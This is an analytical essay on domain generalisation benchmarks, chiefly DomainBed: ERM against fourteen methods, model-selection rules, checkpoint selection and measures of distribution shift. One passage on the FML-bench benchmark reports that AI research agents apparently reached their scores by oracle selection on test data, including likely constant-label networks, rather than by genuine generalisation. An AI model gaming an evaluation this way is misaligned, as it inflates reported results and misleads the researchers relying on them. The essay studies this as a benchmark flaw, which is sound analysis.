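| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% (DIVA) | 98.0% |
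| VLCS | 75.9% (G2DM) | 77.5% |
| PACS | 87.8% (RSC) | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome | 65.5% (DDAIG) | 66.5% |
| Average | 81.6% | 81.9% |

ERM leads on three datasets and by 0.3 points overall. It trails by 2.3 points on PACS, where two other published methods, DSON (86.6%) and EISNet (85.8%), also beat it.

In the July 2020 preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the stronger claim that ERM was state of the art on all the datasets. The best competing PACS score they listed was 84.5%, against 85.7% for ERM. The RSC paper appeared the same month and reported 87.8% on PACS. Once RSC was included in the comparison and ERM's scores had shifted slightly, ERM's average lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.3, and the ICLR version claims a lead only on average.

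Even this small lead depends on the choice of network. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) set the VLCS record with its method, G2DM, using AlexNet, a much older network than ResNet-50. The best model was picked using data from the test domain. G2DM beat ERM by one point in that set-up, where ERM reached 74.9%, but its score is 1.6 points below that of DomainBed's ERM. The older network probably lowered the published score and the selection rule probably raised it, so we can't tell from the two scores which method would do better in a fair comparison.

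The OfficeHome results have a similar problem. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* (DDAIG), train a network to alter images so that a domain classifier misjudges where they came from, then add the altered images to the training data. With a ResNet-18, this method reached 65.5% and ordinary training (ERM) reached 64.7%. DomainBed's ERM reaches 66.5% with a ResNet-50 but only 60.0% with a ResNet-18. The two ResNet-18 results for ERM are therefore 4.7 points apart, far more than the 0.8 points that DDAIG added. The two groups used different optimisers, augmentation and data splits, any of which could explain the gap.

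ERM would have averaged 78.2% over the four datasets with ResNet-18, rather than the published 81.6% with ResNet-50. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give the larger network as one reason ERM did well. They also write that their result does not refute earlier work, because better implementations of some rival methods might still improve on ERM.

### What happened to RSC

Of the four record holders, DomainBed directly tests only RSC, which is one of its fourteen methods. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported that RSC scored 87.8% on PACS with a ResNet-50, against 83.3% for a baseline from an earlier paper. In DomainBed, RSC scored 85.2% and ERM scored 85.5%. RSC therefore went from 4.5 points above the baseline to 0.3 points below it, a change of 4.8 points. DomainBed's stronger ERM accounts for 2.2 of those points, and RSC's lower score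 accounts for the other 2.6.

About 70% of RSC's published gain came from sketches, where it scored 83.4% and the baseline scored 70.6%. In DomainBed, ERM reached 79.3% on sketches, slightly ahead of RSC at 78.2%. Ordinary training with other settings could therefore achieve much of the improvement on sketches that had seemed to come from RSC.

Huang and colleagues also settled the details of RSC by comparing its accuracy on the PACS test styles. With a ResNet-18, they tried discarding six percentages of the features, from 13.7% to 66.7%, and average accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 84.0%. They kept the best value, one third. They then chose how many images in each batch to apply RSC to and added a second way of discarding features. Over all these steps, average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.2%. Using the test domains to make choices like these tends to produce optimistic scores.

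This cannot fully explain RSC's lower score in DomainBed, since RSC reaches only 86.2% there even with oracle selection. Huang and colleagues trained with a different optimiser and much larger batches, and DomainBed's version of RSC may differ from theirs in other ways. The published gain disappeared when the set-up changed, but the original measurement may still have been correct.

### Fourteen methods under the same conditions

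For the second claim, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained every method from scratch. The table gives average accuracies under training-domain validation for ERM and seven of the other methods. The last column is calculated from each method's scores on the other six datasets.

| Method | Average, all seven datasets | DomainNet | Average without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5% | 41.5% | 71.8% |
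| SagNet | 67.2% | 40.3% | 71.8% |
| Mixup | 66.7% | 39.2% | 71.4% |
| MLDG | 66.7% | 41.2% | 71.0% |
| ERM | 66.6% | 40.9% | 70.9% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 33.9% | 70.6% |
| GroupDRO | 64.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| MMD | 63.3% | 23.4% | 70.0% |

The other six methods average between 65.6% and 66.2% over all seven datasets. ERM is therefore fifth of fourteen, with four methods up to 0.9 points above it and nine up to 3.3 points below. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied a t-test and found no improvement over ERM significant at the 5% level. This makes ERM a strong baseline, but the lack of a significant difference between CORAL and ERM is no reason to rank ERM first.

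A rough calculation shows how much the test leaves open. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz print standard errors for the individual datasets but not for the averages. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, they combine to about 0.27 points for ERM's average and 0.18 for CORAL's, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.32. With only three repeats of each method, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way:

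$$0.9\pm 2.8\times 0.32\ \approx\ 0.0\ \text{to}\ 1.8$$

CORAL's true advantage over ERM under this protocol could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points. The lower end deserves some extra weight, because CORAL is the best of ERM's thirteen rivals and the top scorer in a large group has usually had some luck.

The t-test result must refer to the averages, since some differences on single datasets are much clearer. On OfficeHome, CORAL scores 68.7% and ERM 66.5%, each with a standard error of 0.3, so the gap is about five times its standard error. Comparing ERM with thirteen other methods on seven datasets gives 91 comparisons, and four or five of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Still, CORAL ties with ERM on the two MNIST datasets and leads by 0.6 to 2.2 points on the other five, which is modest evidence of a real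 advantage.

The two ties also affect the claim that no method beats ERM by more than one point. Under training-domain validation, all fourteen methods score between 97.6% and 98.2% on Rotated MNIST, and all except ARM (56.2%) score between 51.4% and 52.1% on Coloured MNIST. Including these datasets pulls most differences in the overall average towards zero. Over the remaining five datasets, CORAL averages 64.6% and ERM 63.3%, a lead of 1.3 points. The one-point limit therefore holds for the seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose, but not for these five.

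Small leads of this kind are still common in newer benchmarks. In tests on video and audio, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) finds that the best specialised method beats ERM by 2.0 points, which is about as much as results vary between random seeds.

### How one dataset moves the averages

MMD looks much worse than every other method, but most of its deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scores 23.4% with a standard error of 9.5. DomainNet alone puts MMD 17.5 points behind ERM, and dividing by seven turns that into 2.5 points of the 3.3-point gap between their averages. Leaving DomainNet out gives

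$$\text{ERM: }\ \frac{51.5+98.0+77.5+85.5+66.5+46.1}{6}=70.85$$

$$\text{MMD: }\ \frac{51.5+97.9+77.5+84.6+66.3+42.2}{6}=70.00$$

The gap falls to about 0.9 points. Most of that comes from Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset, where both methods have standard errors above 1.5.

MMD's large standard error on DomainNet suggests that training sometimes failed badly. For example, two repeats at about 33% and one at about 4% would produce exactly these figures. Its errors are large on most of the DomainNet domains, reaching 13.8 points on real images. Oracle selection, which uses the test labels, gives almost the same average, so better model selection would not have found a good network among those trained.

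Dropping DomainNet changes other rankings too. All fourteen averages then lie between 70.0% and 71.8%. IRM trails ERM by about 0.3 points instead of 1.2, and VREx moves from 1.0 point below ERM to 0.1 above. ERM falls from fifth to seventh because DomainNet is one of its better datasets, where only CORAL and MLDG beat it.

The six-dataset average is not necessarily the right one, because it excludes DomainNet. DomainNet holds about three quarters of all the images in DomainBed, and a method that sometimes collapses on a large dataset has a real defect. But the overall average combines small differences on six datasets with large failures on one, so a reader who sees only 63.3% might conclude that MMD is a few points worse everywhere.

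### How much the network and augmentation contributed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran ERM with a smaller network and without augmentation. The last column gives the average of the five scores in each row.

| ERM set-up | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no augmentation | 75.8% | 79.6% | 61.0% | 35.0% | 35.8% | 57.4% |
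| ResNet-18, augmentation | 75.8% | 79.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 78.6% | 83.2% | 67.7% | 41.5% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that using ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 adds 3.7 points to ERM's average accuracy and that augmentation adds 0.5. Both figures are too low for the five datasets that use a ResNet. The printed averages are 62.4% without augmentation and 62.8% with it for ResNet-18, and 66.0% and 66.6% for ResNet-50. They are correct only if they include ERM's results on the two MNIST datasets, which use neither a ResNet nor augmentation and so are the same in every average. When the MNIST results are excluded, ResNet-50 adds 5.0 points without augmentation and 5.3 with it, and augmentation adds 0.6 points to ResNet-18 and 0.8 to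 ResNet-50.

Augmentation also has very uneven effects. With ResNet-50, it adds 4.6 points on Terra Incognita and 2.3 on PACS but lowers accuracy on the other three datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the pretrained networks had already learned from augmented ImageNet images, so part of the benefit was present before fine-tuning began.

On PACS with augmentation, using ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 adds 6.4 points, more than the whole spread between the fourteen methods on that dataset. Earlier papers used a mix of the two networks, and that difference alone could account for a large published gain. It also weakens DomainBed's first claim.

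In their own comparison on PACS, Zhou and colleagues used ResNet-18 for both their method, DDAIG, and their baseline, so a bigger network cannot explain the gain from 79.5% to 83.1%. The baseline may have been poorly tuned, but DomainBed cannot settle this because DDAIG is not one of its fourteen methods.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, a network's accuracy in new domains depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet. In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021), Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues tested six pretrained networks on PACS with oracle selection. ERM's accuracy ranged from 73.3% with AlexNet to 89.0% with Inception-ResNet, and they conclude that networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on PACS. But their ResNet-50 beat their ResNet-18 by less than one point, compared with 6.4 in DomainBed, so the benefit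 of a larger network also depends on how researchers train it. They found that SGD worked much better than Adam, whereas Cho and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also report 76.1% for ERM over six datasets, against 73.5% for CORAL, the best of the specialised methods. Most of the specialised methods' scores came from different networks, so this comparison has the same weakness as DomainBed's first claim. They provide better evidence by retraining the specialised methods on Inception-ResNet, where none improved on ERM and some did worse.

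### Why so many methods tie with ERM

Most of the rivals can match ERM because some of their settings make them behave like it. A penalty method does this when its penalty weight is close to zero, RSC when it discards almost no features, and GroupDRO when its step size is so small that the domain weights stay nearly equal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention penalties that "can be set to zero". Their printed search ranges for the IRM, VREx and MMD penalty weights start at 0.1, so the search can make these penalties weak but cannot remove them.

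Training-domain validation makes weak penalties more likely to be selected, because it selects for accuracy on the training domains, which a strong penalty often lowers somewhat. The effect is clear on Coloured MNIST, where no method scored above 10.5% when the test domain was the one where colour reverses, so even IRM and VREx ended up relying on colour as ERM does.

A method that can imitate ERM can still score below it. Only one draw in six gives IRM a penalty weight below 1, so a search of 20 draws includes about three on average. To match ERM, one of those three must also have a good learning rate, batch size and so on, while ERM has all 20 draws to find them. This may partly explain why IRM and VREx score about seven points below ERM on DomainNet, though a harmful penalty could have the same effect.

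DomainBed's result tables list accuracies but not the selected penalty weights, so readers can't tell from them whether a method that tied with ERM had a useless extra term or one weighted too lightly to have an effect. The difference hardly matters to someone who would tune a model in the same way, since switching from ERM would bring little benefit in either case, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the idea behind a penalty is sound.

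### The authors' advice and its limits

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use ERM, which they call a safe contender, or CORAL, which had the highest average under all three selection rules. The advice is reasonable for tasks like these, but it differs from the common summary that ERM beats the specialised methods. For instance, Teterwak and colleagues (2023) write in *ERM++* that recent studies have shown properly tuned ERM can outperform most of the more complex methods. In DomainBed, ERM has a higher average than nine of its thirteen rivals, but four of those nine are within half a point of it.

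Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their negative result to the setting they tested, and they leave readers to judge whether that setting is relevant to them. They argue that nobody can rigorously prove a broad statement such as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM", because it does not specify an experimental setting. They add that every method assumes a different kind of invariance across domains and that no one can test such an assumption in advance, so the best method may change with the problem.

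The baseline could also improve. Teterwak and colleagues changed the training length, the use of validation data, the starting weights and the regularisation, which raised ERM's accuracy by more than 5% on five datasets with a ResNet-50. DomainBed's 66.6% is therefore the score of one well-tuned version of ERM, and a new method that beats it by a point or two could still lose to a better version.

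## How can a model be chosen when the test domain is unseen?

Suppose a researcher has trained 20 networks with different hyperparameters on photos, paintings and cartoons, and wants the one that will do best on sketches. In ordinary machine learning, the researcher would score all 20 on held-back sketches, but in domain generalisation none are available. Every way of choosing therefore relies on a guess about how the unseen domain relates to the training domains.

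The rule used to select a model has a large effect on DomainBed's results. On Coloured MNIST, IRM is half a point ahead of ERM under one of the three rules and almost ten points ahead under another.

### What each rule assumes

Training-domain validation assumes that the test domain is close to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz connect this assumption to the theorem behind DANN. If the domains are close, a network with low validation error should also have low test error, but if they are far apart, the theorem allows almost any test error.

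Leave-one-domain-out selection assumes that the domains are drawn from one population, but PACS provides only three training domains for each test, which is a small sample of drawing styles. The method also tunes hyperparameters on networks trained on two domains and then uses them for a network trained on three, so a penalty weight chosen with two domains may not suit three. Leaving out several domains at once would need many more training runs, and researchers would have to decide how many to leave out.

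Oracle selection avoids such assumptions only by using labels from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method without a selection rule is incomplete. In the first version of their paper, they argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, since any parameter of a model can count as a hyperparameter. For instance, a researcher could search over the last layer's weights instead of training them, and the search would need the same assumptions about the test data as training did. The argument is especially strong for methods like IRM. Researchers add a penalty in these methods because they expect high training accuracy to be a poor guide to the test domain, so it makes little sense to set the penalty's weight by accuracy on the training domains.

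*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* therefore recommends that anyone proposing a method specify how to select its settings. Methods that lack a selection procedure can still be useful steps in research, and it is reasonable to study them with oracle selection, which uses data from the test domain. Researchers should label oracle scores clearly, limit access to the test domain and never compare these scores with those of a baseline tuned without an oracle.

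Before DomainBed, Krueger and colleagues suggested tuning on all the domains of a different dataset, which works only if the two datasets are similar enough. Albuquerque and colleagues suggested choosing the model with the lowest training loss, including the method's own penalty. On Coloured MNIST, a penalty weight above 40 would make this loss lower for the shape rule than for the colour rule, but someone would still have to choose the weight. DomainBed applies the same three general selection rules to all fourteen methods, so it does not show how a method would perform with a selection rule designed for it.

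No selection rule can work for every possible test domain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They consider two networks that disagree about an image. One possible test domain contains only that image with the label the first network predicts, and another contains only that image with the label the second predicts. The training data are the same in both cases, so a fixed rule that uses only the training data picks the same network in both and is wrong in one of them. Real test domains are less arbitrary, but the proof supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's point that only an assumption about the test domain can justify a selection rule.

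### Coloured MNIST under the three rules

When colour reverses in the test domain, the colour rule is right on 85% of the validation images and the shape rule on only 75%, so training-domain validation selects a network that classifies by colour. This problem is separate from ERM's tendency to learn colour, because even if IRM or VREx trains a network to classify by shape, validation will select one trained with a weaker penalty instead.

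The same happens with networks that use both cues. Suppose a network goes by colour on a random fraction $p$ of the images and by shape on the rest. Its accuracies are

$$\text{validation}=0.75+0.10\,p,\qquad \text{test}=0.75-0.65\,p$$

For each point that validation accuracy rises across these networks, test accuracy falls by 6.5 points, so ranking them by validation accuracy exactly reverses their order on the test domain. Adding more validation images would only make that reversed ranking more certain.

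Leave-one-domain-out selection leads to the same choice here. The colour network averages 85% on the two training domains when each is left out (80% on one and 90% on the other), while the shape network scores 75% on both. The rule also cannot be used to tune some of the penalties. Coloured MNIST has three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for selection leaves only one for training. The variance of a single risk is always zero, so VREx becomes ERM whatever its penalty weight. GroupDRO also becomes ERM because it has only one domain to weight.

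DomainBed's scores on Coloured MNIST, averaged over the three test domains, are as follows:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| VREx | 51.8% | 36.9% | 67.0% |
| MMD | 51.5% | 36.8% | 63.3% |
| ARM | 56.2% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| GroupDRO | 52.1% | 36.8% | 61.1% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 39.7% | 58.6% |

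ERM's 51.5% is the average of 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%. The two high scores come from the test domains where colour usually agrees with the label. For these, the reversed domain is in the training data, so colour matches the label in only about half of the training images and shape is the better cue in validation too. Training-domain validation fails only when the reversed domain is the test domain, where ERM scores 10.0%.

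The leave-one-domain-out scores are low enough to need another explanation. Suppose the training domains are the 80% domain and the reversed one. A network trained only on the first classifies by colour and scores 10% on the second, while one trained only on the second learns the opposite link between colour and label and scores 20% on the first. A barely trained network that gives every digit the same label scores about 50% on both, so the rule selects it. This would give test scores of about 50% on two of the three domains and 10% on the reversed one, where the rule selects a network that uses colour. These scores average 36.7%, and eight of the fourteen methods score within 0.3 points of that.

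With oracle selection, IRM gains 15.7 points and VREx 15.2, while ERM gains 6.3. The searches therefore produced IRM and VREx networks that relied much less on colour, but training-domain validation did not select them. If each method's accuracy on the two easier test domains stays about the same under oracle selection, the averages imply roughly 57% for IRM and 29% for ERM on the reversed domain.

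Better selection would not have helped IRM on the other six datasets, where oracle selection gives averages of 66.7% for IRM, 68.4% for VREx and 70.5% for ERM. On DomainNet, IRM scores lower with the oracle (28.0%) than with training-domain validation (33.9%). This may be because oracle selection cannot use a checkpoint from before the full penalty took effect. But the standard errors are 5.1 and 2.8 points, so the drop could also be due to chance.

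### Does the one-point claim hold under every rule?

The selection rule also affects ERM's place among the fourteen methods and the size of CORAL's lead over it. These are averages over all seven datasets:

| Selection rule | ERM | ERM's rank | CORAL | CORAL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 5th | 67.5% | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 7th | 65.0% | 1.8 |
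| Oracle | 68.7% | Joint 3rd | 69.2% | 0.5 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method improves ERM's average by more than one point under "any model selection criterion", but in their own results CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out selection. The scores on the seven datasets average 64.96% for CORAL and 63.19% for ERM, so rounding does not explain the discrepancy. CORAL is the only exception, as the next-best method, MLDG, leads ERM by 0.8 points.

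Terra Incognita contributes most to CORAL's lead over ERM, with a difference of 4.9 points, followed by Coloured MNIST with 3.0 and OfficeHome with 2.8. On PACS, CORAL is 0.4 points behind. The Coloured MNIST difference probably means little if the rule selects barely trained networks there. CORAL still leads by 1.6 points without that dataset, so the claim fails with or without it.

CORAL's lead over ERM is less certain than its size suggests. Calculated as before, its standard error is about 0.54 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.3. The lead is just statistically significant by this rough calculation, though not by the published t-test, but with thirteen methods compared with ERM, one such result could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim is accurate for training-domain validation and oracle selection, and should have been limited to those two rules.

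All fourteen methods average 2.1 to 5.0 points lower under leave-one-domain-out selection than under training-domain validation. A large part of this drop comes from Coloured MNIST, where ERM falls by 14.8 points, accounting for 2.1 of the 3.4 points its average loses. GroupDRO does slightly better with leave-one-domain-out selection on the other six datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that their results do not mean training-domain validation is the right way to tune.

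The DomainBed paper also takes ERM's higher oracle score as a sign that better selection rules could improve accuracy. The text gives the gain as 2.3 points, but the averages in the paper's table, 68.7% and 66.6%, differ by 2.1. About 90% of the gain comes from Terra Incognita (6.9 points) and Coloured MNIST (6.3 points). On the other five datasets, the oracle, which uses test labels to choose among ERM's 20 networks, improves accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points.

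### Choosing a checkpoint within one training run

Selection also involves deciding which moment of a training run to keep. Accuracy on an unseen domain can rise and fall between checkpoints while validation accuracy hardly changes, so the checkpoint with the best validation score may be a poor one at test. Weight averaging reduces this problem. The researcher averages the network's parameters $\theta$ over the steps since some starting point $t_0$:

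$$\bar\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{s=t_0}^{t}\theta_s$$

The average changes slowly, which reduces the variation between checkpoints. Arpit and colleagues used this in 2022 to make validation accuracy a more reliable guide to test accuracy. Their method, Ensemble of Averages, averages the weights within each of several independent runs and then combines the predictions of the averaged networks, so the result depends less on any single choice of run or checkpoint.

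In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether the quality of a network's probabilities could help choose between checkpoints. They trained ERM, CORAL, GroupDRO, IRM and VREx on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Each combination of method and dataset had four test domains, three draws of hyperparameters and three random seeds, for a total of 540 runs. They saved 51 checkpoints per run, one at the start and one after every 100 steps up to 5,000.

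Their rule first keeps every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best in that run. It then compares these on two measures, using the same validation images. The negative log-likelihood is high when a network gives the true label a low probability. The class-wise calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities for each class are from the actual frequencies. The rule rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 and picks the checkpoint for which the worse of the two values is lowest.

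| Dataset | Test accuracy, usual rule | Test accuracy, new rule | Log-likelihood loss, usual rule | Log-likelihood loss, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 60.87% | 61.06% | 4.272 | 4.236 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.74% | 42.97% | 2.344 | 2.321 |
| PACS | 80.73% | 80.55% | 0.779 | 0.773 |

Liu and colleagues designed the rule on PACS validation data, so the 360 runs on the other two datasets are the fairer test. On those runs, average accuracy rose by 0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to 0.50), so the true effect could be zero. The predicted probabilities showed a small but clearer improvement. Log-likelihood loss fell by 0.030 (interval 0.012 to 0.048), and calibration error also fell.

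The results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The new rule chose a different checkpoint in 264 of the 540 runs. It lowered test accuracy in 118 of those 264, by at least one point in 76. Temperature scaling, a simpler remedy, improved the probabilities more. It divides a network's raw scores by one fitted number, which changes the network's confidence but not its predictions. In a separate comparison, scaling reduced log-likelihood loss from 2.183 to 1.950 for the usual rule's checkpoints and from 2.190 to 1.969 for the new rule's.

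Weight averaging improved accuracy more than Liu and colleagues' own rule did. In 180 further runs on OfficeHome, they averaged neighbouring checkpoints and reached 62.6%, compared with 61.0% for their rule and 60.9% for the usual one. Accuracy was only 48.4% until they recomputed the averaged network's batch-normalisation statistics, so the gain may not come from averaging alone.

They also tried leave-one-domain-out selection for ERM and VREx, which required 216 extra training runs. With the hyperparameters fixed, choosing ERM's checkpoint this way gave almost the same accuracy as training-domain validation, 65.8% on OfficeHome and about 46.2% on Terra Incognita. Calibration error fell from 11.7% to 9.3% on OfficeHome and from 32.3% to 28.6% on Terra Incognita. In DomainBed, by contrast, ERM lost 4.7 points on Terra Incognita under leave-one-domain-out selection, but DomainBed also used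 the rule to choose hyperparameters, which is probably harder.

The first stage of the new rule, the accuracy limit, is essential. When Liu and colleagues selected models by overall calibration error alone, they ended up with the untrained network in 94.4% of the OfficeHome runs, with an average test accuracy of 2.6%. An untrained network is well calibrated despite its low accuracy, because it gives each of the 65 classes a probability of about 1 in 65 and is right about that often.

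The limit would cause trouble on Coloured MNIST, which Liu and colleagues did not test. A network that relies on colour, trained on both ordinary domains, would be about 85% confident but right 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other. Its calibration error would therefore be 5 points in each domain, though zero when the domains are pooled. A network that relies on shape would be 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both, so measuring calibration separately in each domain would correctly favour it. But its validation accuracy would be 10 points lower, and a limit of half a point would exclude it before the second stage. The limit would have to be between 10 and 35 points to admit the shape network but exclude one that guesses at random, and nobody could choose such a limit without already knowing a good deal about the test domain.

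### Repeated feedback from the test domain

Researchers can use the test domain for selection without meaning to. A researcher who tests a method, changes it and tests it again is choosing between versions by their test scores. This is oracle selection, even if no network trains on test labels.

Part of the resulting gain is luck. If someone tries 100 equally good versions whose measured scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 2.5 points above average, and that advantage will disappear on fresh data. The scores also contain real information about the test domain. A network that predicts from colour alone scores 10% on the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST. Someone who sees that score can reverse all the network's predictions and get 90%, which is higher than a perfect reading of the digits' shapes could achieve.

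DomainBed restricts this kind of feedback by allowing only 20 oracle checks. In the preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention a technique from differential privacy, the study of how much published statistics reveal about individual records. The technique adds random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it, which makes it safer to reuse the same validation data.

AI research agents make the problem worse because they can try so many versions. These systems use a language model to propose a change to a method, edit the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked several agents to improve on ERM in DomainBed's Coloured MNIST task. In the February 2026 version, each agent had three rounds of up to 100 steps, and its reported result was the best test score from any step of any round, which is oracle selection with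 up to 300 checks.

ERM scored 22.5% and the best agents 50.4%. Two very different agents, The AI Scientist running GPT-5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.1, had the same score to four decimal places, 0.5036. Most likely, both produced a network that gives every digit the same label, which is right about half the time. This beats ERM on the reversed domain, but it is not a better method of generalisation.

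Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) corrected this when they updated *FML-bench* in May 2026. The agents now see only validation scores. After 100 steps, the benchmark takes the version with the best validation score and runs it once on the test set. Six agents, all using GPT-5.4, attempted 18 tasks three times each.

On Coloured MNIST, ERM's test accuracy was 28.7%. The agents' average gains over three attempts ranged from 6.7 points for Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, to 24.5 points for The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of alternatives. These averages count any result below the baseline as a gain of zero. The best single attempt, by OpenEvolve, gained 45.4 points and reached 74.1%, close to the 75% maximum for a classifier that uses only shape. Four of the six agents had standard deviations of around 20 points across attempts.

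Whether these gains count as domain generalisation depends on where the validation images came from, which Zou and colleagues do not specify. If they came from the two training domains, selection should have favoured networks that use colour and discarded one that uses shape, which makes the 74.1% hard to explain. ERM's 28.7% is also far above its 10.0% in DomainBed under training-domain validation, and close to the 29% implied by DomainBed's oracle results. Both figures suggest that the validation images came from the reversed domain. If so, each agent had up to 100 rounds of feedback from the test domain, even though the final test images stayed hidden.

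The benchmark's other DomainBed task raises a similar doubt. Zou and colleagues report that ERM reaches 86.3% accuracy on OfficeHome, almost 20 points higher than in DomainBed, although they describe using the same ResNet-50 network and averaging over the same four held-out domains. The agents improved on this baseline by 0.5 to 1.4 points on average. A baseline gap this large suggests that the two benchmarks measure different things, so the agents' gains are not comparable with the differences between methods in DomainBed.

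## Could these datasets have revealed a better method?

A method that ignores spurious features can beat ERM only in a test domain where those features mislead. Researchers designed just one of DomainBed's 31 test domains to mislead in this way, the Coloured MNIST domain in which the link between colour and label reverses. In the other 30, a network trained with ERM might rely on backgrounds or textures and lose little accuracy. If so, ERM's near-tie with the specialised methods could be due to the datasets rather than the methods.

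### Measuring two kinds of shift

Sketches contain features that photographs lack, such as pencil lines on a blank page. In Coloured MNIST, red and green digits appear in every domain, and only the link between colour and label changes. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of difference diversity shift and the second correlation shift, and measures each on a scale from 0 to 1.

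Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ stand for features that do not determine the label. $\mathcal S$ is the set of feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $\mathcal T$ is the set that occur in both. The two measures are

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

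Diversity shift is 1 when the two distributions share no feature values and 0 when they share all of them. Correlation shift compares the label proportions at each shared value, and its square-root term gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution.

Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in a single training domain and 10% of the time in the test domain. Each colour covers half the digits in both domains, so the square root is 0.5. For each colour, the two label probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, a total change of 1.6. This gives

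$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\,(0.5\times1.6+0.5\times1.6)=0.8$$

Ye and colleagues estimated 0.67 for a reversal of this size. For milder changes with exact values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, they estimated 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. Their estimates are somewhat low but in the right order. The estimated diversity shift was zero until they coloured the test digits blue, which raised it to 0.93.

Ye and colleagues make these estimates by training a network to tell from an image and its label whether the pair came from the training or the test domain. The network has to find features that differ between the two domains, either in how often they occur or in how they relate to the label. They then estimate how those features are distributed and approximate the two integrals. The procedure needs labelled test images, so it can describe a benchmark, but practitioners can't use it to choose a method for an unseen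 domain.

Diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, while correlation shift dominates in Coloured MNIST. Ye and colleagues also give VLCS as a typical example of diversity shift. The prevalence of diversity shift matters particularly for IRM, because Krueger and colleagues had warned that there is no reason to expect it to beat ERM when only the inputs shift.

Some benchmark designers prefer datasets of this kind. *NICO++* (2023) introduces an image dataset with more covariate shift and less concept shift than PACS, VLCS, DomainNet and OfficeHome, and counts both as advantages. Low concept shift makes the task well defined but leaves little for a method like IRM to correct.

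### Which methods beat ERM on each kind of shift?

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on seven datasets. Four have mainly diversity shift: PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals). Three have mainly correlation shift: Coloured MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles). They kept DomainBed's 20 random settings and three repeats but used a two-layer network for Coloured MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

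On each dataset, a method scores +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it is below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the total scores for ERM and seven of the other methods, with some of the accuracies used to calculate them.

| Method | Diversity score | Average accuracy, diversity | Correlation score | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
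| RSC | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4% | −2 | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| CORAL | 0 | 69.5% | −1 | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3% | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |

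Three methods outscore ERM on diversity shift, two outscore it on correlation shift, and none outscores it on both. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test every method on both kinds of shift.

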